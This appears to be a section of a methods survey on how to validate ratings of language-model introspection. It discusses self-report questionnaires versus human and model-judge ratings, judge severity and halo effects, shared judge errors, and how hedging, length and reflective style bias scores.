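The closest completed study to a multitrait-multimethod matrix with both human and model judges is the 25-model study mentioned earlier, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026). It compared the models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by people and by model judges. The ratings cover five behavioural traits (responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity) but not introspection, so introspection ratings could turn out quite differently. Still, an introspection study would need a similar design and would face some of the same problems.

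### Self-reports, people and judges

Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse." For 240 of them, a model rated its agreement on a 5-point scale. The other 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Every model answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced the five traits. The 100 statements Contreras kept formed very reliable scales, with an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of at least .93 for each trait.

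The models also answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, for 2,500 answers. In one prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for an anniversary dinner. In another, the user asks how many litter boxes two cats need. Three model judges rated the answers, and 151 people gave 906 ratings covering 300 of them. People and judges used the same statement for each trait. For responsiveness, they rated whether an answer fitted the user's situation or was generic.

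| Trait | Agreement among judges (ICC, one judge) | Agreement among people (ICC, average) | Correlation of people with judges, 25 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | .49 | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | .31 | .20 | .25 |
| Boldness | .43 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | .82 | .43 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .61 | .42 | .53 |

People agreed poorly about single answers. The gap between them and the judges is larger than it looks, because the human figures are for an average of several raters. But each model received about 36 human ratings, and averaging these removes much of the noise. Across the 25 models, the correlation between people and judges averaged .51 over the five traits, with a 95% interval of .28 to .66. Deference was the only trait whose interval included zero. For single answers, the correlations ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness.

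The models' self-reports had an average correlation of .09 with human ratings, and only the correlation for verbosity was sizeable (.40). The other four stay between −.18 and .26 after correction for unreliability, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why they are low. In the first version of the paper, self-report scores from the statements and from the situations correlated −.07 on average for the same behaviour, which suggests that part of the problem is in the questionnaire.

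Responsiveness was the exception. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and only .18 with people's, although both rated answers from the same set. The difference between the two correlations (p = .04) would not be significant after correcting for the five traits tested.

When Contreras held average length, formatting and exclamation marks constant across models, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67. This counts against the obvious explanation that both depend on whether an answer looks helpful. Contreras suggests that models may have learned from similar training what a helpful assistant should sound like, and apply this standard both when they describe themselves and when they judge others. The study doesn't test this directly, but if it's right, models could just as easily share a standard for what a self-aware assistant sounds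 like.

Length mattered much more for verbosity. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with average word count, and people's ratings correlated .44. Contreras concludes that judges nearly equate verbosity with length, whereas people give length moderate weight. This may be partly true, since the statement was about giving more information than the user asked for, and some questions need long answers. But noise in the human ratings seems to explain most of the difference. Contreras estimates that even a perfectly accurate measure of verbosity could have correlated only about .56 with these ratings. Correcting for this noise by dividing .44 by .56 gives a correlation of .79, not far below .87.

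### Why 25 models don't settle it

The single-factor bound from the previous section implies that self-reported and human-rated responsiveness should correlate at about .32 or higher. The observed correlation is only .18, which would mean that the judges' scores and the self-reports share something that the human ratings lack.

Sampling error can explain the shortfall, although random error in the ratings can't. All three correlations come from only 25 models, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.36 to +.07, so the data are still compatible with a single factor. If the true difference is −.14 and the interval narrows with the square root of the number of models, the interval would just exclude zero with about 60 models. A study would need about 120 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the models came from the same developers.

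Responsiveness also stands out partly because its shortfall was the largest of the five traits. Deference and guardedness fell short too, by .13 and .07, while boldness and verbosity did not. A test on new models, with responsiveness chosen in advance, would be more convincing.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Contreras reported a correlation of .04 between self-reported and human-rated responsiveness and made the much stronger claim that the pattern was "mathematically incompatible" with a single factor. Even the numbers then available did not support that claim, because the interval for the correlation, −.33 to .34, includes the required .31.

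Contreras later found a scoring error. Each scale includes some reverse-worded statements, such as "I keep my answers short" on a verbosity scale, and the original scores averaged in the responses to these statements without reversing them. The error affected 11 of the 29 responsiveness items, and the original guardedness score correlated −.42 with the corrected one. After the correction, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose from −.01 to .09, and the correlation for boldness rose from −.39 to .10. The main conclusion, that self-reports track human ratings weakly, did not change. For responsiveness, Contreras had originally reported a formal rejection of a single factor, but now calls the result a suggestive pattern.

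The reliability figures did not show the error because Contreras had calculated them with the items correctly aligned. Correlating each trait score with one or two of its clearest items would probably have caught it.

The first version also reported that, on the four prompts designed to bring out responsiveness, models that described themselves as more responsive received lower ratings from people (r = −.45). Contreras called this the clearest result for any single trait. The corrected figure is −.42, and its interval still excludes zero. But Contreras has since estimated the reliability of the human ratings on those four prompts at −.01. Ratings with no reliability contain no consistent differences between models for self-reports to correlate with, so the −.42 is most likely due to chance.

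### Whether judges separate the traits they score

Contreras's judges rated all five traits in one response, so their rating of one trait could have influenced the others (a halo effect). *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined how well judges keep scores separate when they give several at once, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Their instructions were to consider how much each criterion should count and not to mix the criteria.

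If a judge follows these instructions, its five scores should largely predict its verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way. This explained only two to four percentage points more. The better version still left a lot unexplained:

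| Judge | Variance in verdicts left unexplained |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The criteria also overlapped heavily, with rank correlations above .93 between most pairs when averaged over the four judges. Completeness, correctness and style had an internal consistency of about .90 or more, so the judges scored them consistently but barely distinguished between them. Asking the judges to score one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but left the models in much the same order, which suggests that scoring all the criteria at once is not the only cause of the overlap.

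The five scores were nearly a single score, yet for DeepSeek-R1-32B that score had little to do with the verdict. One possible reason for the weak link to the verdict is that Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer from the judge's output, which would add noise for judges that often broke the required format. The correlations are also hard to interpret, since a model that gives more correct answers may really give more complete ones. Without an independent measure of each criterion, we can't tell how much of the .93 comes from the judges. All four judges are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

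For introspection, the regression is probably more useful than the numbers. A study that asks a judge to score accuracy, specificity and hedging separately, and then introspection overall, can run the same regression in a few minutes. If the separate scores explain only 30% of the variance in the overall score, the rubric doesn't describe what the judge is rating.

### Severity

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters on the same material. Correlations can't detect it, as Sunkavalli's essay study shows most clearly. On 977 of its 2,377 student essays, written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at .50 and .53. The 219-point gap between the two judges,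 on a 1,000-point scale, is equivalent to nearly a full point on a 1-to-5 scale.

Trained human raters differed much less than the model judges on the other 1,400 essays, which were in English and came in four sets, each scored by two raters. The two raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the score range in any set, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the range. Part of this difference arises because the extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two raters. On a matched measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

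A judge's severity distorts comparisons between judges. It also matters when a study applies a fixed threshold for "introspective" answers or changes judges partway through, which can happen by accident. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, or about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. A researcher who updated the judge while tracking introspection scores over a year could mistake a change like this for a change in the models.

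Thresholds cause larger problems. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting the judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced this share to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that the human reference failed.

A correction for a judge's severity on one task is unlikely to work on another. Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones moved a judge's severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays. Severity can also depend on the answer's quality. In two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher towards better essays, in one they showed no such pattern, and in one they were harsher towards worse essays. An introspection study would therefore need its own anchor answers, whose correct scores are known.

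### Halo

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first had to remove the correlation between criteria that comes from the essays themselves, since good writers tend to do well on everything. The method is many-facet Rasch measurement, which predicts each score from the essay and the rater. Leaving out a term for repeats, the model is:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − difficulty of the criterion − τ_k

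Here τ_k is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. Halo appears as correlated residuals, where a residual is the difference between the actual and predicted score. The residuals correlate when a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion also tends to score it higher than predicted on the other four. For the 12 judges and the Portuguese essays, this correlation averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49.

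Whether that is a lot depends on how people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison used trained raters of two sets of English essays, whose residuals correlated between .00 and .26, so the judges seemed to show more halo. But the essays, language and criteria were all different. In a later check, 11 judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters:

| Essay set | Judges' halo, median | Judges' halo, range | The two human raters |
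| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No model judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli concludes there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but considers the question open, partly because the check was planned only after the first result was known.

The matched check probably favours the judges. The same people had halo values of .00 to .26 when the statistical model contained only human raters, and .36 to .59 when it also contained the judges. This is probably because the model estimates an essay's quality by finding the best fit to all the raters together, and 11 judges outweigh two people. If the judges as a group consider an essay weak and one person considers it strong, that person's scores will be higher than predicted on every criterion, and the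 calculation counts this as halo. An impression that all the judges share goes into the estimate of quality instead.

In a test with 125 essays and six inexpensive judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median halo from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. This supports the earlier advice to score introspection and its rival traits in separate calls, although about half of the halo remained.

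### Why more judges don't remove a shared error

A simple model shows what averaging can and can't do. Suppose the score from judge j is:

score_j = T + B + e_j

T is the trait, B is an error common to all the judges, such as a liking for reflective prose, and e_j is the judge's own error. If these are unrelated to one another, the average over k judges has this correlation with the trait:

r = σ_T / √(σ²_T + σ²_B + σ²_e/k)

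Only the last term shrinks as k grows. In a constructed case where the trait has a variance of 1 and both errors have a variance of 0.5, the results are:

| Judges | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .75 | .71 |
| 3 | .90 | .77 |
| 10 | .97 | .80 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .82 |

Reliability approaches 1 because it counts B as signal. A researcher who looked only at agreement among the judges would think the ten-judge panel was nearly perfect.

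Human ratings help only if people don't make the same error as the model judges. If human ratings contain T and some random error but no B, their correlation with a very large panel of judges, corrected for unreliability, will be .82, a sign that something is wrong. If people share all of B, the corrected correlation will be 1.00. A correlation like Contreras's .51 between people and judges could come from either situation or from something in between.

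Judges in other studies also shared errors, as Kohli's nine did. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the human reference, so the average of all 12 would still be 88 points too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers seven sets of ratings on ordered scales, and in all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For replies by AI assistants, for example, the average weighted kappa was .66 between judges and .31 between judges and human labels.

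The same study also examined Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, unlike a language model that reasons first. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated the errors, so using a larger model as the judge may not help much.

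Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. If a label is wrong, every competent judge will disagree with it in the same way, and one would expect to find bad labels among the cases where a judge is most confident. Agreement among judges still can't show who is right, because the same pattern can appear when the judges are all wrong or when the human raters are. Someone has to check a sample of the disputed answers.

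### When people should be the standard

Whether agreement with human raters shows that a judge is right depends on what the score is for. If a company wants to know whether users will think a chatbot sounds self-aware, the score is meant to measure people's impressions, so a judge that disagrees with a large and representative sample of users is wrong by definition. Studies of how people come to attribute consciousness to chatbots could reasonably use human ratings this way.

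If the score is supposed to measure whether a self-report is accurate, human raters have no special authority over the model judge, since both see only the text. Human raters with an answer key would be a good standard, but mostly because of the key. Without one, human ratings are a second method with its own errors. The next section discusses some of the features that sway these ratings.

Traits that people can see in the text if they read carefully, such as hedging or deference, fall between these cases. For these traits, the quality of the ratings matters a great deal. The trained raters of the English essays correlated .62 to .77 with each other, and on one of the four sets the best judge agreed with the first rater better than the second rater did (.69 against .62). Contreras's raters were online participants who had practised on two answers, and even their averaged ratings of a single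 answer's responsiveness had a reliability of only .18. For the Portuguese essays, the reference scores came from public practice websites that gave one score per essay and no information about who assigned it. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too strict depends on those scores, though the 219-point gap between judges does not.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* scores each person against the average of the others, which allows a rough comparison of judges with individual people. For chatbot replies about general topics, the judges' average kappa with the human labels was .53, and a single person's with the other raters was .46. For essays by English learners, the judges' average was only .18, and a single person's was .50. It would therefore be sensible for an introspection study to measure, for each trait, how well one person predicts the rest before treating people as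 the standard. If one rater can't predict the others, the study should add raters or train them better before comparing them with a judge.

How to read the result on responsiveness also depends on the choice of standard. Contreras treats the judges' agreement with self-reports as a warning about judges, which assumes that people were right about which models were responsive. But the judges rated all 2,500 answers, while people rated only 300, and the human ratings were noisy. The judges may have detected real differences that people missed, and the models' descriptions of themselves may have been partly accurate. Both readings predict the same three correlations, so testing 120 models would not show which is correct. A researcher could test this without ratings from people or judges by planting specific details in each prompt and counting how many of them the answer uses.

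## Testing whether ratings follow length, hedging or self-reflective style

A script can't detect self-knowledge in a text, although it can count how many planted details an answer uses. A researcher who suspects that introspection raters are responding to length, hedging or a reflective tone therefore has to test for each of these directly.

Direct evidence is scarce. Most of the relevant experiments had people or models rate something else, such as consciousness or the accuracy of scientific claims, so their results apply to introspection ratings only by analogy.

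### What leads people to see a mind in a text

The closest study with human raters is *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025). It used 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. A group of 123 people in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated each one from 1 to 5 for consciousness. Three researchers rated the same passages for eight features, including self-reflection, emotionality, knowledge and fluency. Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each participant:

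consciousness rating = β₀ + β₁ × self-reflection + β₂ × emotionality + … + β₈ × fluency + error

The eight features together significantly predicted the ratings of 82 participants. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 of them and emotionality for 35, and both mostly raised ratings. Knowledge was also significant for 39, but it mostly lowered ratings.

The self-reflection feature is a judged introspection score. Three people rated, from the text alone, how much Claude seemed to recognise itself as a distinct entity and reflect on its internal states. The study therefore relates one judgment of a text to another, and it suggests that many people take reflective and emotional language as a sign of a mind. It can't show whether Claude's reflections were accurate, because nobody checked them. Nobody asked the participants about self-knowledge either, and a person could think that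 Claude is conscious but bad at describing itself, or the reverse.

For introspection ratings, the results on emotionality and knowledge are probably more worrying than the one on self-reflection, because a rater scoring self-knowledge should pay attention to what a model says about itself. But emotional language doesn't make a report more accurate, and a dry technical statement such as "I produce text one token at a time" can be correct. If people rate introspection the same way, they will overrate vivid reports and underrate dry technical ones. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, finds the negative effect of knowledge surprising, since psychologists usually treat competence as part of seeming human. One explanation Comșa offers is that Claude's knowledge was so extensive that it seemed alien.

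The study also has some statistical weaknesses. To check that the features were distinct enough, Kang and colleagues required variance inflation factors below 10. This factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain, so a value just under 10 allows an overlap of nearly 90%. With that much overlap, whether self-reflection or emotionality gets the weight in a participant's regression could be almost random. The paper also gives no agreement statistic for the three researchers' ratings. The researchers were to discuss a passage if their ratings differed by more than 4 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

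The eight features did not include length or hedging. Reflective passages may have been longer or more hesitant than factual ones, and if so, the regressions' estimated effect of self-reflection would include the effects of those differences. The features also failed to predict the ratings of 41 participants, who may have been responding to something unmeasured. In a fairly easy follow-up, a new group could rate the same 99 passages for self-knowledge, and the researchers could add word count and hedge count to the regression.

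### Hedging as a sign of self-awareness

Other research suggests that such a regression should include hedging. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, showed 350 people in the United States examples of model output and asked them to mark what seemed human-like and rewrite it to seem less so. Some participants thought expressions of uncertainty suggested that the system had "some degree of sentience" and could judge how likely it was to be right. Even "Confidence: 100%" had this effect. Some also took long answers as a sign that the system had considered many aspects of a question.

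DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 395 published examples of chatbot output in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They class phrases such as "maybe" and "not quite sure" as expressions of self-assessment, because these phrases suggest that a system knows its own limits. They add that such phrases can usefully warn users that an answer may be wrong. *Mirages* (2023) had already argued that hedging can make a dialogue system seem more human, and *Humanizing Machines* (2025) points out that hedges can imply mental states that a model doesn't have.

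None of this measures how much a hedge adds to an introspection score. Cheng and colleagues report what some participants said, and the taxonomy describes kinds of language without testing their effects. But hedging is more closely linked to introspection than most human-like language is, because a reader who takes "I'm not sure" as evidence that a model judges its own limits well is already attributing self-knowledge to it.

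Model judges may react to hedging differently from human judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges marked down answers to factual questions for containing expressions of uncertainty. Human judges were barely affected, with an accuracy of 87.3% without such expressions and 87.0% with expressions that weakened the answer. The model judges in that study are old, and they were scoring correctness. A judge could penalise "I think" in an answer about geography but reward it in a model's answer about itself, so a study needs to estimate the effect of hedging separately for each judge and each rubric.

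The test also needs a good measure of hedging. A word list would count both "I might be wrong about this" and "it might be fun to try" as hedging. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a judge scores hedging from 0 to 4 using a rubric written for conversations between people who disagree. The rubric gives a low score to "empty filler with no real limit on certainty". This is useful for introspection because a model can add "perhaps" to every sentence without admitting that any particular claim is doubtful.

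### Removing hedging and verbosity with partial correlations

Once a study has measured hedging and verbosity, it can estimate how much of the agreement between people and a judge would remain without them. The usual tool is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two scores after removing what a third score predicts in each:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

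In the constructed matrix of human and judge ratings, human and judged introspection correlate .50. Judged hedging correlates .48 with human-rated introspection and .70 with judged introspection. Removing it gives:

(.50 − .48 × .70) / √((1 − .48²)(1 − .70²)) = .164 / .626 = .26

To remove judged verbosity as well, the same formula is applied to correlations from which hedging has already been removed. Judged verbosity then correlates .26 with human-rated introspection and .53 with judged introspection, and the result is:

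(.26 − .26 × .53) / √((1 − .26²)(1 − .53²)) = .15

About two thirds of the original .50 correlation is gone, leaving .15. If the 300 answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from .04 to .26, so some agreement seems to remain. With averages of 25 models, it would run from −.28 to .53, too wide to be of much use. The remaining agreement may not reflect introspection, because people and the judge may both like emotional language, which this calculation doesn't remove.

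The result depends a lot on who rated the hedging and verbosity. If human ratings of these two traits replace the judge's, the correlation falls only to .35 after the first step and .30 after the second. One reason is the halo effect, which makes a judge's hedging scores resemble its introspection scores, so removing judged hedging also removes part of judged introspection. The earlier analysis of this matrix attributed .15 of the .70 correlation between judged introspection and judged hedging to the judge alone. If that correlation were .55, removing judged hedging would leave .32 instead of .26.

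Counts avoid this problem. There is little reason to measure length any other way, especially since the judges' verbosity ratings in Contreras's study were nearly equivalent to word count. Hedging is harder to control for because no count captures it well, and controlling for a poor measure removes too little of hedging's effect on the ratings.

### When control removes part of the construct

Because hedging is sometimes accurate, removing it can also remove some of the self-knowledge. Two constructed cases show how serious this problem is. In the first, people and a judge respond only to accuracy, and each set of ratings correlates .70 with true accuracy. The count of hedges also correlates .70 with accuracy, because the accurate reports in this sample express uncertainty where it is warranted. In the second, people and the judge respond only to hedging, and each set of ratings correlates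 .70 with the true amount of hedging. The count also correlates .70 with that amount, because it misses many hedges.

| | Raters follow accuracy | Raters follow hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with judge | .49 | .49 |
| People with hedge count | .49 | .49 |
| Judge with hedge count | .49 | .49 |
| People with judge, hedge count removed | .33 | .33 |
| Correct conclusion | The ratings are valid, and control hid part of this | The ratings are worthless, and control missed part of this |

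The numbers are identical, so no analysis of these three scores could distinguish the cases, however large the sample. Finding that the agreement "survives control for hedging" therefore shows very little.

A record of the model's behaviour can show whether a hedged report is accurate. Suppose each report concerns a choice between a safe and a risky investment, and p is the share of 100 such choices in which the model took the safe one. A simple measure of how mixed its behaviour is is 1 − |2p − 1|, which equals 1 for a model that chooses each option half the time and .04 for one that takes the safe option 98 times. "I'm not sure which I'd choose" is accurate in the first case and misleading in the second.

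The researcher can then predict the amount of hedging from this measure and keep the remainder, which is hedging that the record doesn't justify. Controlling for this unjustified hedging leaves justified hedging in the score. The researcher can also check how unjustified hedging correlates with the ratings. It should lower a score for accuracy, or at least not raise it, so a clear positive correlation would mean that the raters are rewarding a cautious tone.

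Length has a milder version of the same problem. A longer report may contain more specific claims about the model, and someone rating self-knowledge could reasonably give credit for them. A sensible test is therefore to compare reports with the same number of claims and check whether the wordier ones score higher.

### Rewriting a report

Partial correlations are used to estimate, from existing answers, how different wording would affect ratings. A more direct method is to change the wording and compare the ratings. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes this for judgments of consciousness. An experimenter would vary signs such as first-person pronouns without changing the underlying system. Because only the signs had changed, a sharp change in people's judgments would reveal something about how people attribute consciousness.

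For introspection, the experimenter should change the claim as well as the style. Suppose a model takes the safer investment 81 times out of 100. A plain and accurate report is "I usually take the safer investment." A more reflective version is "When I turn my attention to how I choose, I notice that I usually take the safer investment." Replacing "safer" with "riskier" makes either version false. These average scores are constructed:

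| | Accurate claim | False claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain style | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Reflective style | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The reflective style adds .6 to the accurate report's rating and .8 to the false one's, an average of .7. Accuracy adds .7 in the plain style and .5 in the reflective style, an average of .6. Style therefore affects this judge's ratings slightly more than accuracy does, and the false reflective report scores .1 higher than the accurate plain one. The 50 sets of reports suggested earlier would give 80% power to detect differences of about .4 standard deviations of the paired differences.

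The judge needs the behavioural record to tell whether "safer" or "riskier" is correct. Without it, a good judge should give both versions the same score. To test a judge that doesn't have the record, a researcher has to change something that can be assessed from the text alone, for example by replacing the claim with an empty one such as "I choose between investments in a way that reflects many considerations." This version should score lower on a rubric for specific self-knowledge.

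Adding "I notice" arguably changes the claim as well as the style, since it asserts that the model observed something about itself. This doesn't matter when the score is for accuracy about investment choices. When the score is for grounding or metacognitive representation, the phrase adds a claim that nobody can check from the text, so a judge shouldn't give credit for it.

### Making the rewrites

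Writing hundreds of versions by hand is slow, so most researchers will want a language model to do it. But models change more than they should. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it was supposed to change only the sentiment of a text. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of sentiment and spelling.

Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice to separate the effect of style from other changes the rewriter makes. Suppose a plain report scores 2.4, its reflective rewrite scores 3.4, and a second rewrite back into plain style scores 2.8. The naive estimate of the effect of style is 3.4 − 2.4 = 1.0. A better estimate compares the two rewritten texts, which gives 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6. The other 0.4 comes from polish that the rewriter adds in both directions. Reber and colleagues developed the method for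 reward models, which score answers during training, but it works with any numerical score.

The proof that the errors cancel out in a double rewrite assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption looks doubtful for introspection, because a model will probably lengthen a report when making it more reflective and shorten it when making it plainer. The double rewrite would then count the effect of length as an effect of style. Setting a word limit for both versions and reporting the average length of each would help.

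### How judges did on both halves of the test

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best existing example of testing both conditions. The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, so the numbers don't describe introspection ratings. Chen and colleagues define two quantities:

S = P(verdict stays the same | the edit doesn't change the correct verdict)

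R = P(verdict changes | the edit changes the correct verdict)

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. Neither is useful alone, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

One model made the edits and another checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit counted only if a majority confirmed the intended result. Seven judges from seven companies gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that S was at least .90. Average invariance was .945, so the judges rarely reacted to edits that should make no difference. But average sensitivity was .319, meaning they missed about two thirds of the edits that should change the score.

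| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of stated conditions | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation presented as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
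| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of .561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had .093. Both had an invariance above .91, so testing only for bias would have shown little difference between them.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the scope of a claim (how many situations it covers) from its strength (how firmly it commits to them). Judges' sensitivity was .383 for edits to scope and .262 for edits to strength, a difference of .121 with an interval from .05 to .19. All seven judges showed the difference, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only .003. Results for the two groups of edits overlap, since judges noticed missing conditions more often than they noticed a wider population.

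The low figure for hedges is the most relevant to self-reports. "I may pick the first option" and "I pick the first option" differ by one word, but only the first is accurate for a model that sometimes picks another option. If judges overlook that word as often in self-reports as they did in scientific claims, they will usually miss the difference between a careful report and an overconfident one. They could still reward hedging in general, because repeated statements of "I can't be certain" are much easier to notice than a single "may".

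The invariance figure of .945 needs more caution because it covers only edits to formatting, formality and clause order, not length. Chen and colleagues had planned two edits that lengthened a sentence without changing its claim, but excluded both because the human annotators didn't agree about them.

The reasons for the exclusion also apply to introspection studies. The model that wrote the longer versions had padded them with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something new. In the first batch, the annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of the 46 padded items. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but one of the three annotators still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim. Padding can change a self-report in the same way. For example, "I notice, as I often do, a preference for the safer option" adds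 a claim about how often the model notices its preference. Chen and colleagues also dropped hedge padding from the list of harmless edits, since adding a hedge weakens the claim. An introspection study should likewise treat an added hedge as a change of claim, and use the behavioural record to decide whether it makes the report better or worse.

At a temperature of zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time. Researchers should therefore score each item repeatedly and compare the change in grade after an edit with the change between repeats.

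A rewriting test would be easy to add to Experiment 4, in which Berg and colleagues scored reflections written after a self-referential prompt. Another model could rewrite the control answers in the present-tense, first-person style of the experimental answers, without adding any claim of conflict or feeling, and the original judge would score them again. If the rewritten control answers scored about as high as the experimental ones, the large differences between conditions would be mostly due to style.

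### Labels that a word count can predict

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with human labels, but this works only if the labels themselves don't follow surface features. Chen and colleagues tested this on public datasets for evaluating judges and reward models. They trained simple predictors to pick the preferred answer in each pair using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Across four datasets, the predictors picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A fifth dataset isn't included in this range because it contained ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

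The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, choosing the shorter answer was correct 59.7% of the time.

These results can be consistent with Norman and colleagues' audit, which put verbosity bias below .011 for all 21 judges. The audit measured how judges react to length, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how well surface features predict the labels. Even if a judge ignores length completely, the people who wrote the labels may have preferred longer answers. The longer answers may also have been better, in which case length would predict the labels without having influenced anyone. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations for MT-Bench.

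The audit doesn't rule out length bias in introspection scores, because its judges weren't using a rubric that rewards a "rich felt state". A judge with no length bias could also acquire one if a researcher kept adjusting its prompt until its scores matched labels that favoured length.

Chen and colleagues suggest reporting a quantity they call validation power:

validation power = agreement among people − agreement of the best surface-only predictor with the labels

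Suppose two people rating introspection have a kappa of .60, and a predictor using only word count and hedge count has a kappa of .45 with their labels. Validation power is then .15, the difference between the two. A judge with a kappa of .50 would be only .05 better than that predictor, even though .50 looks respectable on its own. This check takes a few minutes once the labels exist, and researchers should do it before claiming that a judge "agrees with humans".

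### When a score and its criterion share a bias

Even a more objective criterion than human labels may depend on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, for methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. The standard measure of how well these methods work is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives .50.

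To calculate it, someone has to mark the answers, and the marking contains mistakes. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, Santilli and colleagues' result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = .5 + (true AUROC − .5) × (p + q − 1)

With p and q both at .90, a true value of .80 becomes .74 and a true value of .70 becomes .66. Both methods look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first. If the mistakes are related to the uncertainty scores, however, a poor method can rank above a good one, and a larger sample won't correct the order.

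Answer length biased both an uncertainty score and the marking used to test it in Santilli and colleagues' experiments with four models and four sets of factual questions. The score, a common one, multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers automatically seem more uncertain. Several common marking methods compare the words in an answer with those in a short reference answer, and these tend to mark long answers as wrong. Counting the characters in an answer seemed a competitive measure of uncertainty under those marking methods, but it came last when models judged the answers.

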